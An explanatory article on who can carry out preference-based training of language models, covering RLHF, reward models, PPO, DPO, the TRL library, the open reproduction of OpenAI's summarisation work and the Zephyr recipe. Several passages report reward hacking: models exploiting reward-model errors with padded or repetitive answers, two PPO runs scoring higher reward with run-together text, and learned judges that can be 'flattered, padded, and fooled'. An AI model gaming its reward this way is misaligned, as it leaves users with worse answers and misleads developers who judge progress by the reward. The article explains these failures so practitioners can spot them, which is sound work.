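# Who can carry out preference-based alignment training of language models: software, computing power and data

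## What preference-based training requires

During pretraining, developers adjust a large language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied the right name, then continued with text about an executive order, a gambling law and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar.

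Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn such a predictor into an assistant. One part, preference-based training, makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that people judge to be better. It uses preference data, or comparisons, which are records of a prompt, two or more answers, and a judgment of which answer is better. An early and influential model trained this way was InstructGPT, OpenAI's retrained version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

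A result like that gives others a reason to want the same training. Whether they can do it depends on what it requires, which is easiest to see by following one preference comparison through the process.

### One comparison

PRISM is a public dataset of judgments by 1,500 people in 75 countries on answers from 21 language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that a recent source is worth checking. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. In the usual notation, the prompt is *x*, the preferred answer is *y*<sub>w</sub> (for "winner") and the other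 is *y*<sub>l</sub>.

The record doesn't give the reason for the choice, which may have been the name, the caveat or just the length. It also doesn't establish that the preferred answer is good. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative beside it, and that a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Such records are worth gathering because judging is easier than writing. Lambert's *Lecture 8* illustrates this with a pair of poems about an optimistic goldfish. Plenty of people who could write neither poem can say which they like more.

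### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the form that Ouyang and colleagues made standard, has three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers write example answers, or demonstrations, and the model trains to imitate them with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. For the South African question, a labeller would write a good reply, and training would raise the probability of each of its tokens. After enough training, the model answers a prompt instead of continuing it. But SFT needs people who can write good answers, and because it only provides examples to copy, it cannot mark "Jacob Zuma" as the worse reply.

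Next comes the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Ouyang and colleagues took an SFT model, removed the last layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities, and trained it to output one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). They had no correct scores to train it on, only comparisons. The bridge between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort:

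$$P(\text{the labeller prefers } y_w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}} = \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *s*<sub>w</sub> and *s*<sub>l</sub> are the reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected answer. Suppose it gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose Ramaphosa 82 times in 100. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labeller's actual choice. The labeller chose Ramaphosa, so the loss is 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would raise the Ramaphosa score relative to the Zuma score much more strongly. Averaged over thousands of comparisons, these adjustments produce a model that can score prompts and answers no labeller has seen.

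Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's published recipe for post-training a model of 106 billion weights, reports the scores a public reward model gave to answers in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons for helpful and harmless dialogue. The preferred answers averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41, a gap of 4.18, and the fact that both averages are negative has no significance.

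The formula also allows for disagreement between labellers. If two labellers each independently pick the better answer 82 percent of the time, they will agree in about 70 percent of cases. Ouyang and colleagues measured 73 percent agreement among their own labellers. Comparison data is therefore noisy, and the invented scores above imply about as much disagreement as real comparisons tend to show.

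The last step needs prompts but no further judgments. The model generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. The expectation comes from yet another network, the value function. PPO also limits how far a single update can move the model. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and generated answers, is

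$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model (a frozen copy of the SFT model) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The subtracted term grows as the trained model comes to favour answers that the reference model would rarely have given. Without it, training tends to find the places where the reward model is wrong. Liu and colleagues list the usual symptoms: repetitive, long-winded or overdressed answers that score well and that people dislike.

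PPO uses four networks (the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the value function) and generates text throughout training. Much of RLHF's reputation for difficulty comes from this step.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave most of that machinery out. The objective above has an exact solution: the best possible model gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this means that any model is already the best one for some reward, namely

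$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) that contains no reward model at all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

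The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. β converts these changes into rewards. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to fit a comparison, so the model stays closer to where it started. As before, σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability, and 𝔼 averages over the comparisons.

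Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the Ramaphosa answer from −40 to −35 and lowers that of the Zuma answer from −6 to −11. The bracket becomes 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The two words "Jacob Zuma" are still more likely than the exact wording of the long reply, but the loss depends only on change relative to the reference model. The comparison's effect on the weights is also scaled by a factor that shrinks as the model comes to fit it, here from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left out this factor.

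DPO needs no separate reward model, value function, reinforcement learning or generation of new answers during training. It still needs the reference model, an SFT model to start from, and all the comparisons. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, on models of up to 6 billion weights, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

DPO is simpler than PPO, but in its basic form it trains on previously collected answers, which another model may have written, while PPO trains on scored answers that the model generates during training. Lambert's chapter describes on-policy data, meaning answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, as particularly important for RLHF, though he adds that the need is not well documented. Chang and colleagues gave this as their reason for choosing reinforcement learning over DPO.

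### What a run needs

With either method, a run needs a starting model, software, computing power and comparisons. It also needs someone with the skill to combine them and tell whether the result is an improvement.

The starting model and the software are free to download. Chang and colleagues started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model, and write that public base models have lowered the barrier to this kind of research. Open-source libraries implement the algorithms. TRL, one of the most widely used, includes both PPO and DPO.

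The computing power required varies enormously with a project's aims. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 4 billion weights with PPO on 5,000 prompts. Each run took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), or under 30 GPU-hours. The SFT stage of Rufus-Air alone used 512 faster GPUs for about 13 days, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours. Little of that difference has to do with preferences, because the Amazon team was teaching its model reasoning, coding and tool use from nine million examples.

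Both groups used public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family instead of collecting any comparisons themselves. The models' makers had already trained them on a large set of comparisons. This approach is common, but it still depends on someone having gathered the judgments.

Preference-based training requires skill, and the cost of skill is harder to estimate than that of any other input. The Amazon team had public prompts, a public reward model and a large cluster, and several of its attempts at RLHF still went wrong. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following. HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, had prompts that the reward model could not score consistently. Scientific reasoning got worse while the training reward rose slowly, so the reward alone would not have revealed the harm. A lack of know-how also slowed the adoption of DPO. The paper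 appeared in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no clearly influential model used the method until that autumn, when people found that it needed a lower learning rate (the size of each step in training).

### Where a program can check the answer

Part of the South African question can be scored without a human judge, since a program could search the reply for "Ramaphosa" and return 1 or 0. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates answers, an automatic check scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO uses the scores to update the model. The method suits mathematics and programming because answers can be checked against a known solution and code can be tested. It has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning and takes a growing share of the computing power used in post-training. If automatic checks could replace comparisons for every task, a shortage of comparisons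 would not limit who can train models.

In a controlled test, Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics with a checker fell well short of training on chat prompts with a reward model when the task was open-ended. They used the same base model, algorithm and number of prompts, and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the two methods performed about equally well, raising the base model's score from 71.6 percent to 79.8 with the checker and 79.2 with the reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers against another model's, the checker-trained model won 29.9 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent for the model trained on chat prompts. Another group's model, trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, still won only 30.3 percent.

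The judge in AlpacaEval is itself a language model, so its preferences may overlap with the reward model's, but the difference persisted on a second benchmark after a correction for length and formatting. The prompts also mattered, since applying a reward model to mathematics problems gave a score of only 34.3 on AlpacaEval.

A rubric, a set of written criteria that a language model applies to each answer, is a compromise between checks and comparisons. Rubrics are attractive because, as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains, reward models apply broadly but need comparisons and are hard to inspect, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. To test how much of human preference rubrics can capture, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, gathered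 317 million existing human judgments from seven fields, with examples ranging from merged code to upvoted jokes. They tried to predict these judgments in three ways: with programs alone, with programs and written criteria, and with a model trained directly on the texts and judgments.

Programs accounted for between 13 and 80 percent of the directly trained model's success, depending on the task. Written criteria added a good deal but left a gap of up to 26 percent in mathematics and 28 percent in coding, and of more than a third in creative writing and peer review. On a mathematics forum, automatic tests of correctness predicted which answer would be accepted only slightly better than chance. Upvotes and acceptances also reflect fashion and circumstance. Spangher and colleagues corrected for many such influences but do not go so far as to call what remains taste. Even so, their directly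 trained models, with a modest 8 billion weights, did better than written criteria because they learned from the judgments themselves.

Developers therefore use both kinds of reward. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes a two-part reward system, with one part for tasks that have a checkable answer and the other based on learned preferences. Chang and colleagues put the checkable stages early and RLHF last because a learned judge is easier to game. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that such judges can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". The RLHF stage raised Rufus-Air's win rate in creative writing from 38.6 to 53.0 percent. In the PRISM example, the program can confirm the president's name, but it takes a comparison to learn whether the reader wanted the remark about checking a recent source.

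### Three meanings of being able to do it

People who disagree about whether anyone can now do RLHF or only a few companies can are often talking about different achievements.

The least demanding option is to run a known method on public comparisons. A person downloads a model, a library and a dataset (or a reward model already trained on one), and trains the model to give the preferred kind of answer more often. The three-hour runs of Yin and colleagues are an example. Anyone who reuses a public dataset, however, trains the model towards the preferences of the people who labelled it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

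A team with its own aim may need to collect new comparisons. A clinic that wants its model to refer patients to a nurse sooner, for example, will probably find no public dataset that fits. It has to write prompts, generate answers (preferably from its own model), write instructions and find judges. Lambert's chapter puts the cost of doing this well with human judges at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and describes vendors who favour large customers. The training pipeline also has to work before the first batch arrives, or the data will become outdated while the team repairs it. Many new teams therefore use AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging. This is far cheaper, but when the judge works from written instructions, somebody must first describe the aim in writing, and the gaps that Spangher and colleagues measured give reason to doubt that the description will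 capture it fully.

The most demanding goal is to match a laboratory's whole post-training, which combines SFT, preference training and verifiable rewards in a long sequence of stages. According to Lambert, training leading models takes teams of tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing. Rufus-Air is an instructive attempt because the developers of GLM-4.5-Air had post-trained the same base model. With public data and no new human annotation, the Amazon team's model beat the developers' own version on every reported benchmark except creative writing, where it won 53.0 percent of comparisons and theirs won 60.3 percent. That result comes from one benchmark with one language model as judge, and Chang and colleagues do not trace the cause. But creative writing is among the benchmarks in their table where automatic checks help least and the quality of the preference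 data should matter most.

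## Reproducing OpenAI's summarisation training, and what the TRL library now supplies

Amazon's researchers could mostly rely on working RLHF software when they trained Rufus-Air, but in 2020 hardly anyone outside the large laboratories could. That year Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which used comparisons to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Their method had the three steps that InstructGPT later made standard. OpenAI released the comparisons, the code and a trained model with 1.3 billion weights. Yet the first open reproduction of the paper's central pattern, that results improve with model size, did not appear until March 2024.

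Part of the delay arose because Pythia, the family of open models used in the reproduction, only came out in 2023. But outsiders also lacked know-how. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) sets out 25 details of the training, some of which the team could find only in OpenAI's code and some of which it had to guess. The comparisons had been free for years before outsiders could show that they had made full use of them.

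### The reproduction

The team came from Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models and datasets), the Mila institute in Montreal and the games company NetEase. They chose to reproduce the older summarisation work rather than InstructGPT partly because answers to general instructions are hard to judge. They give the example of 800 lines of generated code. A Reddit summary is only a few dozen tokens long, and a bad one usually has a visible fault, such as an invented fact. Short texts also shorten training runs, so the team could try again sooner when an experiment failed.

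Many Reddit users end a long post with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a brief summary, which gave OpenAI ready-made demonstrations. The SFT set has 116,722 posts with summaries. The reward model trained on 92,858 comparisons, each containing a post, two summaries, the source of each summary, and a labeller's choice. For PPO, the team reused the SFT posts as prompts and had the model write a million summaries, or between eight and nine per post.

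Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. They repeated every run with four random seeds (different random starting conditions) because reinforcement learning results vary by chance. They used a single learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each step. This left less room for lucky tuning. They used machines with eight H100 GPUs, but for the largest model they still had to move the reference model and the reward model from GPU memory to ordinary memory.

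Performance rose with model size at each step. On comparisons held out from training, the reward model predicted the labeller's choice 62.8 percent of the time at 1 billion weights, 66.9 percent at 2.8 billion and 68.9 percent at 6.9 billion. Guessing would score 50 percent, but the test was hard. The training comparisons cover 47 pairings of summary sources and the test comparisons 241, so the reward models had to judge many kinds of summary that were not in their training data. GPT-3.5 then compared each finished model's summary with the Reddit user's own, and chose the best 6.9-billion model's summary nearly 80 percent of the time. The two larger models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion model, though they had the advantage of size.

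GPT-3.5's judgements are questionable because PPO made the summaries longer, and GPT-3.5 may favour longer summaries regardless of quality. Huang and colleagues therefore compared summaries of similar length. The PPO models still beat the SFT models at every length, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

Two of the four runs with the smallest models failed, although they earned a higher total reward, which PPO maximises, than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. When the team read some, they found text with the spaces removed, such as one that began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The penalty for moving away from the reference model should have prevented this. It is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the PPO objective. With β at 0.05 and KL divergences of about 50 and 85 in the failed runs, the penalties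 were about 2.5 and 4.25 points, and the run-together text evidently earned more than that from the reward model.

The reward model probably contributed to the collapse. At the two larger sizes, the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73 and 77 percent of comparisons. At the smallest size, agreement was below 40 percent, which is worse than chance. Training against such a reward model may well teach a model unwanted behaviour, although the other two runs at that size did not collapse.

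### Four ways to spoil a run without an error message

Most programming faults cause a crash, but RLHF code with a wrong detail tends to finish running and produce a worse model. Whoever is training the model then can't easily tell whether the code, the data or the method is at fault.

Padding is one possible source of error. A GPU processes examples in batches, and all examples in a batch must have the same length, so the code fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens and leaves these out of the loss. Programmers often use the end-of-text token, which marks where a text stops, as padding. If the code then leaves out every end-of-text token, it also leaves out the genuine one at the end of each summary, so the model is never trained to stop. The loss still falls as it should, and the fault shows only later, when the model finishes a summary and keeps writing. Huang and colleagues used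 a separate token for padding.

The end-of-text token matters again when the reward model scores a summary. A reward model made from a language model outputs a number at every token, but training adjusts only the number at the last one, so the rest are meaningless. In an example from the team's smallest model, a summary ended with "leave me alone?", and the number was −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. A program that reads the score two tokens too early will run without an error, but PPO will train the summarisation model to raise a meaningless number.

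Some summaries reach the length limit without an end-of-text token and so have no valid score. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave all of these a fixed score of −1. Whether −1 is a penalty depends on the reward model's zero point, which training on comparisons does not determine. One reward model might give the average human summary a 4, while another, just as accurate, gives it a −4. With the second, an unfinished summary at −1 scores better than a decent finished one, and PPO will teach the model not to stop. OpenAI avoided this by shifting the scores so that the human summaries averaged zero. Its paper mentions this step in a single sentence, which a reader could easily mistake for a minor detail.

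A third fault is starting the value function from random weights. This function supplies the expected score that PPO compares each result against. At first its predictions are noise, so the early updates push the model in arbitrary directions. By the time the predictions improve, the model may have drifted away from the good SFT model it started as. OpenAI started the value function as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score summaries. According to Huang and colleagues, this can greatly improve the early updates and reduce drift. A run without this step still finishes, and the reward may still rise.

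Dropout is a standard method of reducing overfitting by switching off a random part of the network at each pass. PPO compares the probability of an answer under the current weights with its probability when the model generated it. Before the first update the weights have not changed, so the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, two passes through the same weights give different probabilities, and PPO responds as if the weights had changed. The varying probabilities also make the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off in all three steps.

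Even a careful reader of the 2020 paper could set the reward model's starting weights incorrectly. The paper gives the spread of those weights in the last layer as 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the width of the model, but OpenAI's code uses the square root of that number. For a width of 2,048, the code's value is about 45 times larger. People found such details by working through the code line by line, as Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) had already done with OpenAI's earlier 2019 code.

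### How the know-how became software

Hugging Face's package page, *TRL*, credits nine authors, including Lambert and three of the people behind the reproduction (Huang, Rasul and Tunstall). In a library like this, a detail that was hard to work out can become a default, so users get it without having to know about it.

TRL's DPO trainer, for example, switches off dropout unless the user asks for it. Early users of DPO had to discover for themselves that it needs a low learning rate. TRL now sets the rate to 10⁻⁶ by default, a fiftieth of the usual default in the more general Hugging Face software it is built on, so users avoid the problem even if they have never heard of it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also gives settings for reproducing the methods of particular published papers.

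Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (March 31, 2026) announced the library's first version with a promise of stability, more than six years after the project's first line of code. By then TRL had more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Other projects had built on it, chiefly Unsloth and Axolotl, which have thousands of users between them. LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning tool, also relies on TRL for preference training. When the TRL team renamed a setting or changed a default, these projects broke.

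The team responded by dividing the library into a stable part and an experimental part. Changes that break existing programs are supposed to reach the stable part only in a major new version, while anything in the experimental part may change or be removed in any release. The stable part began with SFT, DPO, reward modelling and two reinforcement learning methods, RLOO and GRPO. GRPO has the model write several answers to each prompt and scores each answer relative to the group, so it has no value function to initialise.

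In June 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* listed PPO, which Huang and colleagues had worked hard to reproduce, among its experimental trainers. The team weighs how many people use a method against the effort of maintaining it, so the placement is not a judgement of how well PPO works. Yin and colleagues still chose PPO for their 2026 experiments, and Zhou's *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline* (2026) is an O'Reilly tutorial on implementing SFT, a reward model and PPO, work that was a research result in 2024.

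New versions of TRL have come out quickly since March. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes version 1.14, which was out by September 10 and lets GRPO train a small LoRA add-on to the model on one machine while other machines generate the answers. KTO, which had moved to the stable part of the library by version 1.11, may matter more to people short of comparisons, because it trains on single answers marked good or bad rather than on pairs. Many services already collect that kind of feedback through thumbs-up buttons.

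### A DPO run, step by step

Each comparison in TRL has three fields: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. In the PRISM example, the prompt would be the question about the South African president, the chosen answer would be GPT-4's reply about Ramaphosa, and the rejected answer would be "Jacob Zuma". If a dataset names these fields differently, the user renames them with a few lines of code. In conversations, each message also has a role (user or assistant), and TRL adds the speaker markers that the particular model uses.

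One command then starts a run:

```
trl dpo --model_name_or_path Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B \
    --dataset_name trl-lib/ultrafeedback_binarized \
    --output_dir my-first-dpo-model
```

For example, a user can specify a small open-weight model with 600 million weights, a public set of comparisons and a folder for the result. TRL downloads the model and the data, uses the model's starting state as the reference model and turns the text into tokens. It then computes the DPO loss in batches of eight comparisons per GPU and updates the weights, stopping after three passes through the data.

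The command leaves every other setting at its default. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for this part of the library, lists well over a hundred settings. Most people can ignore nearly all of them, but the right values for a few depend on the user's data and aim, which the library's developers cannot know.

| Setting | Default | What the right choice depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Whether it already writes answers of the kind in the comparisons |
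| β | 0.1 | How far the user wants the model to move from its starting point |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | Whether all weights change or only a LoRA add-on, for which about 10⁻⁵ is typical |
| Passes through the data | 3 | How many comparisons there are, and how repetitive |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens | The length of the prompts and answers |
| Form of the loss | The original DPO loss | How noisy the comparisons are, and how good the preferred answers |
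| Evaluation during training | Off | Whether the user has anything to evaluate with |

Beginners are most likely to overlook the choice of starting model, and TRL will accept an unsuitable one without warning. Thinking Machines' guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* recommends a model that already produces text like that in the comparisons. If it doesn't, the guide advises either a light round of SFT first or new comparisons between the model's own answers.

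The length limit can also do harm without being noticed. If a prompt has 900 tokens and each answer has 400, TRL keeps the first 1,024 tokens of the combined text, so each answer loses its last 276 tokens, including the end-of-text token. If the labeller preferred one answer for its conclusion, the reason for the preference is missing from the data. In the Reddit work, OpenAI cut over-long posts at a paragraph break and kept the summaries whole, which is another of the 25 details.

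Padding also remains an issue. When a model has no padding token, TRL uses the end-of-text token, which Huang and colleagues advise against. This should do less damage in TRL, since the example code in Hugging Face's *Training customization* selects an answer's tokens with a separate mask instead of by their identity. A user who writes a new data-preparation step could reintroduce the problem.

TRL offers 15 variants of the loss, and choosing among them requires knowledge of the comparisons. One variant requires an estimate of how often labellers picked the wrong answer. Two others differ in how they treat the preferred answers. The first makes these answers more likely, which is sensible if they are better than what the model already writes. The second makes them less likely, though not by as much as the rejected ones, which suits a model that already writes better answers than the preferred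 ones. To choose between the two, somebody has to read a sample of the model's answers next to the preferred ones. Users can also write their own loss in about 15 lines and leave the rest of the trainer unchanged. Liquid AI extended the DPO trainer in this way to stop reasoning models from repeating themselves.

During training, TRL reports the loss, the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, the gap between them, and how often the chosen answer has the higher reward. The loss starts at about 0.69 and should fall, but walkinglabs warns in an online guide to these logs that a lower loss is not always better.

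Changing the numbers in the earlier example shows why. There, the loss fell to 0.31 while the Ramaphosa answer became more likely. Suppose instead that its log-probability falls from −40 to −45 and that of the Zuma answer from −6 to −21. With β at 0.1, the rewards are −0.5 and −1.5, so the gap is again 1 and the loss again 0.31. But the model is now about 150 times less likely than before to give the answer the participant preferred, and the probability that both answers lost has gone to a third answer that no labeller has seen.

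Hugging Face notes that DPO usually works more by pushing down rejected answers than by raising preferred ones. In Huang and colleagues' DPO runs on the Reddit comparisons, the rewards for both preferred and rejected answers generally fell. They also found that DPO's implicit reward predicted labellers' choices less accurately than a separate reward model did, at all three model sizes. They are unsure why, but suspect it may be because a reward model only has to change a single output, while DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens. Their test measured prediction, so it doesn't show that DPO produces models that write worse summaries.

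### How the libraries compare

TRL's developers published a comparison with eight of its competitors alongside version 1.0. The table below shows the parts relevant to preference training. Ray is a system for coordinating programs across machines, and vLLM is a program that generates text quickly.

| Library | Direct training on comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Burden of operating it | Downloads a month |
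|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Low: one GPU is enough | 3.0 million |
| OpenRLHF | DPO only | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | High: needs Ray | 3,600 |
| veRL | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Very high: Ray and a separate generation engine | 101,600 |
| PRIME-RL | None | A variant of GRPO | High: separate vLLM server | Not given |
| PipelineRL | None | GRPO | High: vLLM running alongside training | Not given |
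| OAT | DPO, SimPO and others | PPO, GRPO, online DPO | Medium: vLLM for reinforcement learning | 218 |
| Tinker | Building blocks only | Building blocks only | Low: hosted service | 363,300 |
| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO and ORPO, through TRL | PPO, through TRL | Low: one script | 25,600 |
| torchtune | DPO only | PPO | Low: one script | 370,900 |

These ratings of TRL's rivals come from the TRL team itself, in March 2026, and should be read with some care. Hugging Face acknowledges that TRL is not the best on every count, but a team is likely to compare libraries on the features it chose to build. The original table lists "no" for preference training on Tinker, a hosted training service from Thinking Machines, and notes that Tinker offers low-level building blocks. Yet Thinking Machines' guide includes a ready-made recipe for DPO on Tinker, with a choice of three public comparison datasets.

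"None" in the second column also has a narrow meaning, which is that a library lacks methods such as DPO that train on comparisons directly. veRL has PPO, so someone who already has a reward model can use it for the last step of RLHF. But according to the TRL team, it has no method for going straight from a file of comparisons to a trained model. Three of the nine libraries lack such a method, and all three are demanding to operate. Their developers built them for large-scale reinforcement learning, often with verifiable rewards, where most of the effort goes into generating answers fast enough.

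Downloads can outnumber users, because automated systems download a library again every time they rebuild a program, and anyone who installs a tool that depends on TRL downloads TRL as well. On GitHub, the site where programmers share code, LLaMA-Factory had 69,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and TRL had 17,800. LLaMA-Factory therefore had almost four times as many stars as TRL but less than a hundredth of its downloads. Both measures show that many people are interested in this training, but not how many have finished a training run or got good results from one.

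The added complexity of the heavier libraries is useful at scale. Users have run veRL on models with 671 billion weights. TRL can spread its work over several machines, but it has no built-in way to split a single layer of a model between GPUs, which the largest models need. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk from November, argues that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining had by early 2023. Free software such as TRL has done much more to ease a DPO run on a small model than the whole post-training of a leading one, and the difference in the resources they need is growing.

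### What the user still has to bring

The TRL team says people currently rely on "vibes" to tell whether a training run has gone wrong. They see a falling loss and a rising reward, look at a few samples and persuade themselves that the run is working. In March 2026 the team was planning to add automatic warnings that a beginner or a coding agent could act on. One would appear when all the answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. Another would suggest a lower learning rate when too many updates are too large.

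Such warnings will catch faults that show up in the training metrics. The fault in the failed Reddit runs showed up in the KL divergence, which Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends watching together with the average reward. Someone who watched only the reward would have kept the two broken models and discarded the good ones, although reading a single summary from either broken model would have revealed the problem.

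Training curves can show that a run has a problem, but they don't reveal on their own which fault in the data or the run caused it. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* suggests a different learning rate if the loss won't fall. For further help, people ask each other. In the forum thread *DPOConfig*, a user posted curves from a DPO run, and a reply explained that negative rewards don't mean that training has failed. It then suggested a different variant of the loss if the preferred answers were worse than the model's own, an added SFT term if the model had lost its fluency, and an allowance for wrong labels if the comparisons were noisy.

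Evaluation is even more the user's responsibility, because TRL runs none by default. Its instructions for adding a custom measure include a template function that returns zero, with a comment where the calculation should go. The developers once added a common component for judges that would score a model's answers, but hardly anyone used it because it didn't match the way people evaluate their models. The team now keeps it mostly as a relic. Evaluation was easy for Huang and colleagues because they had a human summary for every post and a task simple enough for GPT-3.5 to judge. The clinic that wants earlier referrals to a nurse would have to write its own test questions and decide what counts as early enough.

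In *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, Lambert calls data the largest factor in whether this kind of training succeeds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), say that the quality and variety of the comparisons set the upper limit on the result. Both are opening remarks by experienced people, and neither comes with a measurement. Zhang and colleagues go on to cut the computing needed to generate answers and train on them to a third, but they worked with existing public collections of prompts and comparisons.

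Huang and colleagues relied on 92,858 comparisons collected by OpenAI, which came with little explanation. The smallest reward models did no better than chance on one batch of test comparisons, and nobody outside OpenAI could say what was different about that batch. Some records also have a confidence rating from 1 to 9. The largest reward model agreed with labellers 77 percent of the time at a rating of 9 and 80 percent of the time at a rating of 1. Huang and colleagues took a rating of 1 to mean very low confidence and could not explain why agreement there was so high. Agreement was lowest in the middle, at 59 percent for a rating of 4 and 58 percent for a 6, and there are no results for a 5. The scale most likely ran from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, with 5 as a tie. If so, anyone who kept only the high ratings would have thrown away half of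 the clearest judgments.

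## Zephyr: training without reinforcement learning or human labellers

Huang and colleagues relied on comparisons made by OpenAI's labellers. In October 2023 a Hugging Face team that included Huang and several other TRL developers trained a chat model, Zephyr-7B, with no human annotation (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023). They replaced human demonstrations with dialogues generated by GPT-3.5, human comparisons with ratings by GPT-4, and PPO with DPO. Zephyr-7B was one of the earliest prominent uses of DPO.

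### The recipe

The team started from Mistral 7B, an open-weight base model from the French company Mistral AI and the strongest of its size at the time. For SFT they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. The model they first trained on the whole set got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitals in about 5 percent of the data and filtered out the unwanted replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

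Zephyr's DPO training used one comparison for each of about 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. It made three passes through the comparisons, with β set to 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half of TRL's current default. Runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours.

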